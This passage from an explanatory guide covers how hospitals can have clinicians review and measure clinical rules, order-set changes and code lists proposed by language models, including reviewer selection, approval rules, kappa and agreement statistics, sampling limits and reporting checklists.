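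The reviewers advise using judges for triage, logging their versions and prompts, and leaving uncertain or high-stakes cases to clinicians. For proposed rules, a judge can set the order in which clinicians read proposals or mark the ones that need a specialist, but approving proposals is the clinicians' job. If the judge also discards proposals, it will sometimes discard good ones, and nobody will know unless clinicians read a sample of the discards.

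### Choosing the reviewers

Clinicians differ widely in how well they judge. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* reports on eight clinicians who sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes. Kappa between each clinician and the agreed answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. These clinicians were applying an existing classification, which should be easier than judging a new rule. The results of a project with one reviewer therefore depend heavily on who that reviewer is. A short trial on proposals with settled answers would reveal large differences between reviewers before the review begins.

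Reviewers should first be matched to suggestions by specialty. In the Vanderbilt study of order sets, the physicians found it hard to rate suggestions for highly specific clinical situations. Liu and colleagues propose that an expert in decision support sort the suggestions first and send each one to a physician in the relevant specialty, who can review it when convenient.

Reviewers also need to know how their own hospital's record system works. In an earlier Vanderbilt study, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023), five clinicians rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from human experts for improving seven alerts. The top-rated suggestion came from a human expert, who proposed that fellows (doctors in specialist training) also see an alert about nausea after surgery. Another expert pointed out that the same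 alert checked for a history of nausea in the patient's problem list but not in the anaesthetist's latest assessment. Neither ChatGPT nor a clinician from another hospital could have identified where the hospital's anaesthetists record this.

At least one reviewer should also come from outside the project, because people who have spent months on a tool want it to work and may rate it too generously. In the order-set study, the three physicians who rated the suggestions were also co-authors of the paper. Their ratings were unflattering, so they do not seem to have favoured their own system, but a hospital approving real rules need not take the risk of biased reviews.

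### Showing what a proposal will match

Reviewers should see both the wording of a proposal and the codes or patients it will match. In the invented example below, a model has proposed an addition to a list of heart-failure codes. The two codes in the example are real.

| On the reviewer's screen | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the rule | Find patients with heart failure and invite them to a specialist clinic |
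| Proposal | Add every code whose description contains "hypertensive heart disease" |
| Codes matched | I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure; I11.9, hypertensive heart disease without heart failure |
| Patients added | 130 through I11.0; 2,100 through I11.9 |
| Sample of patients | Ten short summaries for each code, chosen at random |

A cardiologist who saw only the phrase might well approve it, since high blood pressure often leads to heart failure. If shown the codes, the same cardiologist would accept I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) and reject I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure), which accounts for more than nine in ten of the added patients. Reviewers can also use the counts to decide where to spend their time, because a doubtful code that matches thousands of patients deserves more thought than one that matches three. For an order item,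 the corresponding figure is how often doctors already order it separately when they use the order set.

The rest of the screen can follow the 2023 alert study. For each alert, the reviewers saw a description, its full logic and a link to further details, such as a screenshot. The researchers mixed the human and machine suggestions in random order, without labels, and removed the record numbers that only the human experts had used. Reviewers could still have guessed the source from length alone, since ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 134 characters and the human ones 58.

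A hospital that has only a model's proposals to review would need its own experts to write some rules to mix in with them. Mixing the two would help keep reviewers from assuming that every item came from the model, and would show whether the model adds anything the experts missed. Even without expert-written rules, the team can hide the model's explanation, its stated confidence and the number of runs until a reviewer has given a first answer. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's suggestion less carefully than one otherwise would.

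### Accurate suggestions and useful ones

The Vanderbilt order-set study shows why reviewers need to be asked more than one question. Liu and colleagues built a system of five agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different roles and instructions. The first looked for missing, outdated or unsuitable items in the order set. The second searched the medical literature, and the third picked out the most relevant passages from a library of about 52 million words, including textbooks, journal summaries and the hospital's own handbook for trainee doctors. The fourth looked up each drug's class and whether it was still on the market. The fifth turned their findings into a list of suggestions. A manager program selected which agent ran next, and every agent received what the others had written.

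To develop the system, the researchers took 45 of the hospital's order sets, removed one correct drug from each and added one that didn't belong. The system suggested restoring 41 of the 45 missing drugs and removing 38 of the 45 wrong ones. The researchers had adjusted the prompts on these same order sets, so the system would probably do worse on new ones. A planted error is also easier to define than a real one because its correct answer is known, whereas an order set in daily use may have nothing wrong with it.

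For the main test, three physicians with formal training in building tools for the hospital's record system rated 96 suggestions for nine frequently used order sets. They scored each suggestion from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table gives the share of suggestions that scored 4 or more.

| Quality | Suggestions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% |
| Usefulness | 19% |
| Feasibility | 16% |
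| Direct impact | 12% |

The physicians found no invented facts but judged 11% of the suggestions redundant. They also disagreed a good deal, and in 44 cases one gave a score of 4 where another gave a 2. One of the three then reviewed 639 suggestions for another 62 order sets and marked 122 (19%) as useful. Most order sets had at least one useful suggestion, and the typical set had two.

A suggestion can be correct but not worth adding. One suggestion was a set of baseline laboratory tests for patients admitted to behavioural health. Reviewers gave it a low score for usefulness because they could not tell whether the order suited the way staff there worked. The suggestion of apixaban after knee replacement was correct and could go straight into the order set, and the researchers submitted a request to add it. Hospital data also supported it, since doctors using that order set often ordered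 the drug separately.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the low share of useful suggestions. They had designed the system to suggest too much rather than too little, and experts had already revised the most popular order sets several times. The 2023 alert study found a similar gap with an earlier model. Its reviewers rated ChatGPT's suggestions about as relevant as the human ones, but less useful (2.7 out of 5, against 3.5).

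The researchers then had a separate copy of GPT-4o score the usefulness of all 639 suggestions, to filter out those a physician would not want. At first its scores were almost unrelated to the physician's (kappa 0.06). After it was given the 96 suggestions from the first test as examples, with the physicians' ratings and comments, kappa rose to 0.41, which the researchers class as moderate agreement. A filter built on the new scores removed 186 suggestions (29%) and kept 92% of the useful ones.

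With the filter, a reviewer would read about four suggestions to find a useful one, instead of five. It would also discard about ten useful suggestions. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers fitted the filter to the same 639 ratings they used to measure its performance. The physician who made those ratings had also helped supply the examples, so the judge may have learned that person's preferences rather than what makes a suggestion useful in general.

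The researchers also did not measure how many needed changes the system had missed, or check whether each suggestion could be traced to a source. Analysing an order set cost only $0.29 to $0.58, so the hospital could run all 1,496 of its sets for less than $900. But at ten suggestions per set, physicians would have about 15,000 suggestions to read.

The researchers did this work in 2024 with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Mukherjee's June 2026 study suggests how much newer methods have improved on the related task of assembling code lists. In earlier work on 3,744 published lists, GPT-4o wrote codes from memory. On average, 17% of its codes were in the published list, and it found 10% of the list's codes. In the new study, a search program first gathered an average of 791 candidate codes for each list, and GPT-5 chose among them. On average, 63% of its choices were in the published list,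 and it found 61% of the list's codes.

The improvement is large, though some of it comes from giving the model candidates to choose from. On average, more than a third of GPT-5's choices were still not in the published list. Some of these may be good codes that the list's authors missed, as Mukherjee acknowledges, but only a clinician could tell which. Mukherjee presents the method as a way to help people who maintain code lists and says it still needs a trial with them.

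Newer models will probably make fewer factual errors in order sets as well. Suggestions that are accurate but not useful may decline more slowly, because many of them result from the model lacking information about the hospital.

### What to ask

The questionnaire from the 2023 alert study is a good starting point. Reviewers rated how far they agreed that a suggestion was understandable, relevant, useful, acceptable without edits, redundant, inverted (for example, an exclusion that should have been an inclusion) or likely to contribute to bias. They also said whether the suggestion made them want to change clinical work outside the alert, and could add comments.

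Reviewers need separate questions about whether a suggestion is useful and whether it is acceptable without edits, because a good idea can contain errors. For example, ChatGPT proposed adding several drugs that suppress the immune system to an alert about live vaccines. One of them, "etanerfigut", does not exist, though the name resembles etanercept, a real drug. The reviewers gave the suggestion 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 2.2 for acceptability without edits, a difference that a single question about whether it was good would have hidden.

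For a routine review, eight scales per proposal are too many, and a score of 3 doesn't settle anything. Five questions with the answers yes, no and unsure should be enough:

1. Is the proposal clinically correct for the purpose of this rule?
2. Does it do something that the rule set doesn't already do?
3. Would it improve the rule in this hospital?
4. Can it go in exactly as written?
5. Could it harm or wrongly leave out any group of patients?

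Reviewers should give a reason for every "no" and suggest new wording if they would accept a changed version. After any change, the software has to work out again what the proposal matches and the reviewers have to vote again, because a small edit can bring in many more patients.

### One approval or two

When two clinicians review each proposal, the team should decide how to handle disagreements before it sees the votes. It can admit a proposal if either clinician approves, as Lotspeich and colleagues did, or only if both approve.

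In this invented example, a model makes 500 proposals, of which 400 are good and 100 are bad. Each of two reviewers approves 95% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Both reject a good proposal 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both approve a bad one 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time.

| Decision rule | Good proposals admitted, of 400 | Bad proposals admitted, of 100 |
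|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 380 | 20 |
| Either of two approves | 399 | 36 |
| Both approve | 361 | 4 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 397 | 10 |

"Either approves" rejects almost no good proposals, but about one in twelve of the proposals it admits is bad. With "both approve", about one in ninety is bad. "Both approve" keeps out 32 more bad proposals but rejects 38 more good ones, so it is the better choice if a bad proposal does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a good one does good. That is likely for treatment recommendations and for exceptions that silence an alert. "Either approves" may be better for a research list that the team will later check against patients' charts, because that check can remove a bad code but can't restore one the reviewers rejected.

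The looser rule, "either approves", is safe only when most of the proposals are good. If only 100 of the 500 were good, close to the share that physicians found useful in the order-set study, it would admit 100 good proposals and 144 bad ones, while "both approve" would admit 90 good and 16 bad.

These figures are correct only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is rarely true. Two cardiologists with similar training who read the same persuasive wording will tend to miss the same things. Suppose that ten of the 100 bad proposals look right to everyone, and that each reviewer independently approves one in nine of the other 90. Each still approves 20 bad proposals overall, but both approve the same ten and about one more. Requiring both to approve therefore lets through about 11 bad proposals instead of four.

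If *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' decisions on the bad proposals, requiring both to approve lets through 4 + 16*r* of them. That is four with no correlation and 20 with perfect correlation, in which case the second reviewer catches no additional bad proposals. A physician and a pharmacist may therefore make a better pair than two physicians from the same department. Showing reviewers the matched codes should also help, since it removes one cause of shared mistakes.

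The last row of the table, where a third reviewer settles disagreements, is often the best compromise. The first two reviewers disagree on 70 of the 500 proposals, and the third, who is as accurate as the others, reads only those. Compared with "both approve", this recovers 36 good proposals and lets in six more bad ones. DynAIRx used such a casting vote for what Aslam and colleagues call boundary codes, which suggest a condition without establishing it. The team marked these codes in its files so later users could decide differently.

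When one reviewer knows something the other doesn't, discussion settles a disagreement better than a third reviewer's casting vote. Suppose a pharmacist rejects a drug code because one ward uses that drug for another purpose. The physician will probably agree on hearing the reason, but a third reviewer who had never worked on that ward might side with the physician and outvote the pharmacist. Reviewers should record their answers before they talk, or they may defer to whoever is more senior. If they disagree about how broad the rule should be, the person responsible for the rule should settle its purpose first, because further discussion of individual codes won't resolve the disagreement.

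If both reviewers approve a bad proposal, nobody looks at it again, so neither a casting vote nor a discussion will catch it. The team can send a random sample of the unanimous approvals to a third clinician, preferably one from a different specialty.

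## Measuring proposals against expert judgement

After the reviewers vote, the team can count how many of the model's proposals they approved and how often they agreed with each other. Clinicians vote only on what the model proposed, so neither figure accounts for additions it missed. The results also depend on which experts the team asked, because competent clinicians often disagree about the same proposal.

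### Acceptance and omissions

The acceptance rate, the share of proposals that reviewers approve, measures how free the model's list is of bad rules. To find out which rules are missing, the team needs a second list that experts write before they see the model's output, because experts who have already read the model's proposals will tend to think of the same rules.

In this invented example, a hospital wants to add drugs to an alert against giving live vaccines to patients with weakened immune systems. Two pharmacists first write down 12 drugs they think are missing from the alert. The model then proposes 15 drugs, six of which are also on the pharmacists' list. Reviewers see all 21 drugs in random order, without being told who or what proposed each one. They approve the pharmacists' 12 and three of the nine that only the model proposed.

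| | On the pharmacists' list | Not on their list |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposed it, reviewers approved | 6 | 3 |
| Model proposed it, reviewers rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Model did not propose it | 6 | Unknown |

The acceptance rate is 9 of 15, or 60%. The model found 6 of the pharmacists' 12 drugs, or 50%. A model that proposed only three well-known drugs might have an acceptance rate of 100%, but it would miss at least nine of the 12. A model that listed every drug in the pharmacy would find all 12, but its acceptance rate would be near zero.

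The team can also roughly estimate how many good additions both the model and the pharmacists missed. If the model found half of the pharmacists' drugs, it may have found half of all the good ones. Its nine approved drugs would then be half of a total of 18. The two lists together contain 15 good drugs, so about three would still be missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The team's estimate is probably too low, because pharmacists and models are both more likely to list the best-known drugs.

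The pharmacists' list is incomplete too. A team that scored the model against that list alone would count the three new drugs as errors, even though the reviewers approved them.

Sivasothy and colleagues compared models' rules with triage rules for COVID-19 patients that senior clinicians had written and two hospitals had used. They ran each model's rules on 3,277 sets of readings from 109 patients and counted how often the risk level matched the one from the clinicians' rules. The average match rate ranged from 32% to 71% for older models such as GPT-4o, depending on the model and the prompt. For three reasoning models, including Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, it ranged from 32% to 82%.

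These percentages measure how closely the models matched the clinicians' rules. Nurses checked the hospital system's risk levels and could override them, but the researchers left out the nurses' corrections when they compared the models with the system's levels. A model would therefore have scored lower for proposing a rule that corrected a mistake in the clinicians' rules.

The comparison showed that when the prompt did not name the variables to use, the models wrote rules for detecting COVID-19 instead of rules for triaging people who already had it. This problem could easily go unnoticed in an acceptance rate, because a clinician reading such rules one at a time might find each of them sensible.

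If nobody has time to write a list in advance, the team can remove some correct items from a rule set and see whether the model restores them, as Liu and colleagues did with their order sets. This gives an exact count of hits and misses. However, it tests only for items somebody had already thought of, and a model may supply those more easily than the ones everyone overlooked.

### What a sample can rule out

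If a third clinician checks 60 randomly chosen unanimous approvals and finds no errors, the error rate among all the unanimous approvals could still be about 5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 60 random approvals contain no errors is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the team can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 4.9%.

Dividing 3 by the number of proposals checked approximates the upper limit on the error rate, which here is 3/60, or 5%. To lower the limit to 1%, the clinician would have to check 300 proposals without finding an error. Among 400 approved proposals, an error rate of 5% would mean 20 bad rules.

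When reviewers find errors, the team should report the error rate with a confidence interval. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a Kenyan study of a model that advised clinicians, reports a 7.8% rate of harmful recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5% to 9.3%. That interval is based on 1,469 records. With a tenth as many and the same rate, it would have run from roughly 4% to 13%.

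These calculations assume that the proposals are independent, but codes from the same search term tend to be right or wrong together. If "infection" is a poor sign of the condition, most of the codes it matches will be poor signs too. Suppose the 60 checked codes came from six search terms, ten from each. If the codes from each term were either all correct or all wrong, the clinician would in effect have checked six independent proposals, and the error rate could be as high as 39%.

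Real codes fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of codes, *m* is the number from each term, and *ρ* is how similar codes from the same term are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 60 codes provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the limit is about 24%.

In the study by Lotspeich and colleagues, the 421 codes that clinicians approved came from only 115 search terms. A confidence interval around the 82% endorsement rate would therefore be too narrow if it treated every code as independent. With a fixed amount of reviewing time, a team learns more by reviewing a few codes from each of many terms than by reviewing many codes from each of a few terms.

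### Comparing the model with people

The 2023 alert study by Liu and colleagues is still the clearest direct comparison of a model's suggestions with those of human experts. The human suggestions came from Clickbusters, an earlier programme at Vanderbilt in which 24 physicians and informatics specialists reviewed the hospital's alerts and eliminated 70,000 unnecessary warnings a week. Four physicians and a pharmacist had suggested 29 changes to the seven alerts in the study.

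The alerts covered live vaccines for patients with weakened immunity, nausea after surgery, unsuitable orders for infants with bronchiolitis, very frequent doses of artificial tears, unreviewed allergy lists, anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy, and warfarin without a recent clotting test. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a description of each alert and its logic. They asked which exclusions to add and, for some alerts, which drugs or diagnoses to add. ChatGPT produced 36 suggestions.

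Five specialists in decision support (four physicians and a pharmacist) rated the mixed, unlabelled suggestions by scoring the statements in the study's questionnaire from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average score for each statement.

| Statement about the suggestion | ChatGPT | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| I understand it | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| It includes relevant concepts | 3.6 | 3.8 |
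| It is useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| I can accept it without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| It makes me want to change work outside the alert | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| It may contribute to bias | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| It is inverted | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| It is redundant | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Overall score | 3.3 | 3.6 |

ChatGPT did significantly worse on usefulness, acceptability without edits and the overall score. The researchers found no significant difference on the other scales, but with so few suggestions they could have missed a modest one.

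Nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had made more suggestions than the humans, but only a quarter of its suggestions reached the top 20, compared with 38% of theirs. Six of ChatGPT's nine concerned the live-vaccine alert, where the task was largely to name drugs and treatments that weaken the immune system, which requires only general medical knowledge.

The overall score is the least informative figure in the table. It averages all eight scales, after reversing the three on which a high mark is bad. A suggestion could be perfectly clear (5) and fairly relevant (4), but useless, unacceptable as written and of no wider interest (1 each). If it were not biased, inverted or redundant, it would get three more 5s and average 3.4, slightly better than ChatGPT's average. Of ChatGPT's 36 suggestions, 27 scored at least 3 overall, but only 15 scored at least 3 for usefulness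 and two for acceptability without edits.

Even the usefulness score can mislead. One of ChatGPT's best-rated suggestions was to exclude patients receiving chemotherapy or radiation from the live-vaccine alert. Taken literally, this would turn off the alert for some of the patients who most need it. The reviewers apparently took it to mean that these patients should not receive the vaccine, and rated it 4.5 for usefulness and 2.6 for acceptability without edits.

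The reviewers' ratings had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores, of 0.86. The researchers class this as good, but it describes the average of five people's ratings. By the standard conversion, one reviewer's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.55. Their version of the measure also ignores whether one reviewer marks everything lower than the others. A hospital with a single reviewer is therefore unlikely to get ratings as consistent as 0.86 suggests.

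ChatGPT's 2.7 for usefulness would be hard to interpret without the human suggestions. Experts did better, but reviewers still wanted to edit most of the experts' suggestions. The 2025 order-set study found a low share of useful suggestions, but it had no human suggestions for comparison, so nobody can say whether experts would have done better.

An editor can rewrite every suggestion in the same style so that length and tone don't reveal which ones came from the model. Evaluators can also adjust for length in the analysis, as *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) did when comparing answers to diabetes questions from a model and from clinicians. Each of the 288 answers received three ratings. The model's answers were longer and scored 0.78 points higher out of 5, and the difference in length did not explain the gap.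 Adjusting for length can't remove differences in tone, so it is also worth asking reviewers to guess the source of each item, because accurate guesses show that the blinding has failed.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the alert study with a model from 2025 or 2026. The study's scores come from a model that is now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The design is still worth copying, and a hospital that has kept its experts' past suggestions already has half of the material it needs.

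### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they barely read the proposals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the share of proposals on which they agree and *C* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

*κ* = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Suppose two reviewers vote on 100 proposals as follows:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
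|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 78 + 6 of the 100 proposals, so *A* is 0.84. Each approves 86% of the proposals. If they voted at random at that rate, both would approve 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of the time and both would reject 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0% of the time, so *C* is about 0.76. Their agreement is therefore about 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 24. Kappa is the ratio of the two, (0.84 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), which is 0.34 when calculated with the unrounded *C*.

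The high approval rate accounts for much of the gap between the 84% agreement and the kappa of 0.34. If the two reviewers had both approved 42 proposals, both rejected 42, and each approved eight that the other rejected, they would still have agreed on 84%. But chance agreement would have been only 50%, and kappa would have been 0.68.

Kappa can fall below zero even when reviewers usually agree. If two reviewers each reject five proposals out of 100 and never reject the same one, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the same effect with more than two reviewers.

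Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a real example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked for an eye abnormality in 60 dogs and decided which were fit to breed. For the left eyes they agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly every dog. When the researchers changed the data so that the examiners failed about half of the dogs they agreed on, without changing the disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

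A low kappa can reflect real disagreement, not just a quirk of arithmetic. Of the eight left eyes that at least one examiner failed, both failed only one. In the example of 100 proposals, both reviewers rejected only six of the 22 that at least one rejected. The review is meant to catch bad proposals, and these reviewers mostly disagree about which ones are bad.

Two further measures show this. Let *a* be the number of proposals that both approve, *d* the number that both reject, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or only the other approves. Positive agreement is then 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), and negative agreement is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*). For the 100 proposals, positive agreement is 156/172, or 91%, while negative agreement is 12/28, or 43%. For the dogs' left eyes, positive agreement was 94% and negative agreement was 22%.

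Some researchers prefer a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence and bias. For two choices it equals 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the observed agreement, so the 84% agreement in the example gives 0.68. This version allows comparisons between studies with different approval rates, but it adds no information to the observed agreement. Kowalska and colleagues advise using it alongside kappa rather than in its place.

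They also warn against the labels often attached to kappa, such as "fair" or "excellent", because the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The dog examiners' kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on another. A confidence interval is more useful than a label. With 100 proposals, a kappa of 0.34 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.6, which ranges from almost no agreement beyond chance to a respectable amount.

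The simplest safeguard is to print the four counts, from which readers can work out all of these measures for themselves.

### Experts as a standard

High agreement is reassuring only if the experts who agree are right, and studies that compare models with experts often reveal as much about the experts as about the models. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the medical specialty suited to each diagnosis in a set of emergency-department records. Four clinicians then checked its answers in pairs, and each pair reviewed 200 cases.

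The researchers report an overall error rate of 2.63%, but one clinician judged 9.15% of the answers incorrect, while the other three averaged 0.68%. One of those three checked the same 200 cases as the strict clinician and found no errors.

Clinicians may also disagree with a model because they are answering a different question. Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*, used ChatGPT-4o to decide whether entries in pregnancy records matched terms in two standard vocabularies. A physician judged the same 1,401 pairs and agreed with the model on 1,285 (92%). Of the other 116, he rejected 98 that the model had accepted and accepted 18 that it had rejected.

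The researchers then asked him to review the disagreements again, this time using the criterion from the model's prompt, which was to accept a term only if it meant the same as the record or something broader. He withdrew 11 of his 18 acceptances. He had thought those matches were good enough for the study's purposes, though they did not meet the criterion.

Clarifying the criterion was sensible, but it should have happened before the first round. The physician reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistakes he and the model shared stayed in the data, and his agreement with the model was likely to rise. His second answers were also no longer independent of the model's.

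The model did not always apply its own criterion better than the physician did. In 57 of the 98 pairs that only the model accepted, the term was narrower than the record, and the prompt had told the model to reject such pairs. Another 27 pairs described two different diseases. The physician also had good reasons for some of the acceptances he kept. For example, he matched "mechanical ventilation" with respiratory failure requiring assisted ventilation, because a patient on a ventilator presumably has respiratory failure.

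The choice of pairs also affects agreement. In a second dataset, the same physician and model agreed on 78% of pairs found by searching for similar meanings and 91% of pairs found through links between vocabularies. The model accepted 42% of the pairs from the search but 15% of those from the links, which included many easy rejections. If the physician accepted pairs at about the same rates as the model, kappa would be roughly 0.55 and 0.64, a much smaller difference.

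A consensus between two experts is usually a better standard than one expert's judgement, but it matters how they reach it. *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models* (Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4 sorted 4,553 terms from patients' records with how a psychiatrist and a psychologist sorted them. One clinician sorted each term, the other reviewed the decision, and the two then settled any differences. Because the second clinician saw the first one's answer, the study can't show how often they would have agreed independently.

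GPT-4 and the clinicians agreed well on whether a term concerned mental or physical health, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa was 0.62 when GPT-4 sorted the 846 mental-health terms into 42 categories, and 0.69 when it sorted the 3,707 physical ones into 19. The kappa for physical terms may be inflated, because a language model had suggested categories to the clinicians when they built that part of the standard. If they accepted some of its mistakes, GPT-4 would be scored as correct for making the same ones.

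Some disagreements came from missing information. The clinicians counted "gunshot wound" as a mental-health term because they knew all the patients had come to an emergency department with a mental-health problem. GPT-4 was given only the words and classified the term as physical. When an evaluation tells the experts the purpose of a rule but leaves it out of the model's prompt, the results partly reflect that omission.

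Experts may also reject advice that follows published guidelines. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's recommendations on breathing support. They judged 95% of the recommendations consistent with the guidelines but agreed with the recommendation in only 65% of cases. In 30% of cases, they thought the model had left out something clinically important. Scoring the model against the guidelines alone would have overstated how often the physicians agreed with it.

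### Handling disagreement

The hospital needs one decision on each proposal, so a third reviewer or a discussion can settle disagreements. The reviewers' first votes are more informative for measuring the model, because the final decisions don't show how doubtful some of them were.

Dropping the items that experts disagree on is the worst solution, because they are usually the hardest. *POET* (2026) reports on a system that suggests eligibility criteria for clinical trials. Two clinicians rated 200 suggestions, and the researchers kept only the 145 on which they agreed. A language model's ratings matched both clinicians' on 112 suggestions, which is 77% of the 145 but only 56% of the original 200. If the model had matched one of the two clinicians on every dropped suggestion, it would have matched at least one clinician on 84% of the 200.

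Reporting a range avoids this problem. In the example of 100 proposals, both reviewers approve 78 and at least one approves 94, so the acceptance rate is between 78% and 94%, depending on whether a proposal needs two approvals or one. Reporting a single figure would overstate how certain the rate is.

Gaber and colleagues report such a range for a second task, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether a predicted diagnosis matched the real one. At least one of two clinicians agreed with its verdict 96% of the time, but both agreed only 71% of the time. Since each verdict was a yes or a no, the model agreed with exactly one clinician whenever the two disagreed with each other, and only then. The 25-percentage-point gap is therefore the clinicians' own rate of disagreement. That rate was about 20% for one pair and 30% for the other, and no model could have agreed with both clinicians on those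 cases.

A wide range may mean that the instructions were unclear. The team can read a few dozen disputed proposals, rewrite the parts of the criterion that reviewers understood differently, and have the reviewers vote again on a fresh sample. If they still disagree, the uncertainty is probably clinical, and the team should state this in the report.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge these figures only if they know how the team produced them. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items for medical research with these models. The table applies the items most relevant to reviewing proposed rules.

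| Item in TRIPOD-LLM | What to report about the proposals |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and date of use | The exact version that produced each batch |
| Prompts, settings and how the team developed them | The full prompts, the number of runs, and any rule sets used for both tuning and testing |
| Assessors' qualifications and instructions | Each reviewer's specialty and role in the project, and the questions they answered |
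| Number of people who labelled the data, and their agreement | How many proposals had two or more independent votes, and the four counts for each pair of reviewers |
| Comparison with people or other standards | Who wrote the experts' list or the human suggestions, and whether they had seen the model's output |

The guideline covers every kind of medical study with language models, from chatbots to summaries of records, so it omits some details that matter for rules. The team should also state how many approvals a proposal needed, how many proposals reviewers changed before approving them, and how many search terms the codes came from. The team should also report how many additions experts wrote to cover what the model missed, or say that nobody looked for omissions.

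A checklist does not set a standard for how good the results must be, so a team can report a weak evaluation in full. It is therefore best to publish the proposals with each reviewer's first vote and reasons. Another hospital can then apply a stricter approval rule, or have its own clinicians review the same list and see where they disagree with the original reviewers.

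## Checking that approved rules say what was meant

Clinicians usually approve a rule as a sentence, but the hospital runs it as code. Someone therefore has to check the rule's logic, the second of the four validation questions, before anyone tests it on patients' records.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, advises doctors to consider an urgent scan for pancreatic cancer in people "aged 60 and over" who have weight loss and at least one of seven other signs. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used this advice as a worked example in a prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their example code required an age greater than 60, which excludes people who are exactly 60. It also required "unexplained weight loss", although the guideline specifies only weight loss. The rule the model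 wrote for the same advice contained neither mistake.

Other errors occur when a recommendation depends on context given elsewhere in the guideline. Under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes", for example, a guideline doesn't repeat in every recommendation that the patient has diabetes. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors (diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys) into formal rules. An expert checked 565 of the rules and found about 80% correct. In 63 of the 111 incorrect rules, the model had left out this kind of context, so the rule would apply to too many patients.

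Software can catch some faults without a clinician. *PathWISE* (2026) describes a system that turns cancer-referral flowcharts into code and checks it with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler reports malformed code, references to data fields that don't exist, and mismatches such as comparing a date with a number. If a medical concept has no approved code, the system inserts a marker for a person to resolve, so that the model doesn't invent one. The compiler can't detect a valid rule with the wrong meaning, such as one that says "over 60" instead of "60 and over".

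### Units, thresholds and missing data

Reviewers should check units first, because later tests mean little if the numbers are on the wrong scale. British laboratories report blood glucose in mmol/L, so an alert for low blood sugar might use a threshold of 4. American laboratories report it in mg/dL, where the same level is about 72, so the alert would never appear. Conversely, a kidney alert for creatinine above 1.5 mg/dL would appear for practically everyone in a hospital that records creatinine in µmol/L. Each threshold should include its unit, and the software should reject results in any other unit.

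The programmer then compares every threshold with its source, checking the number, the direction and whether a value equal to the threshold counts. The direction is easy to overlook. For example, the albumin threshold in Lotspeich and colleagues' roadmap appears to be reversed.

Clinicians need to decide how a rule should handle missing data, because many rule languages, including the one Gupta and colleagues used, treat anything absent from the record as false. For example, NICE recommends a particular CT scan for people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. In code, a patient whose jaundice nobody recorded also meets the "no jaundice" condition. The researchers acknowledge the problem and want hospital systems to distinguish absent signs from unknown ones.

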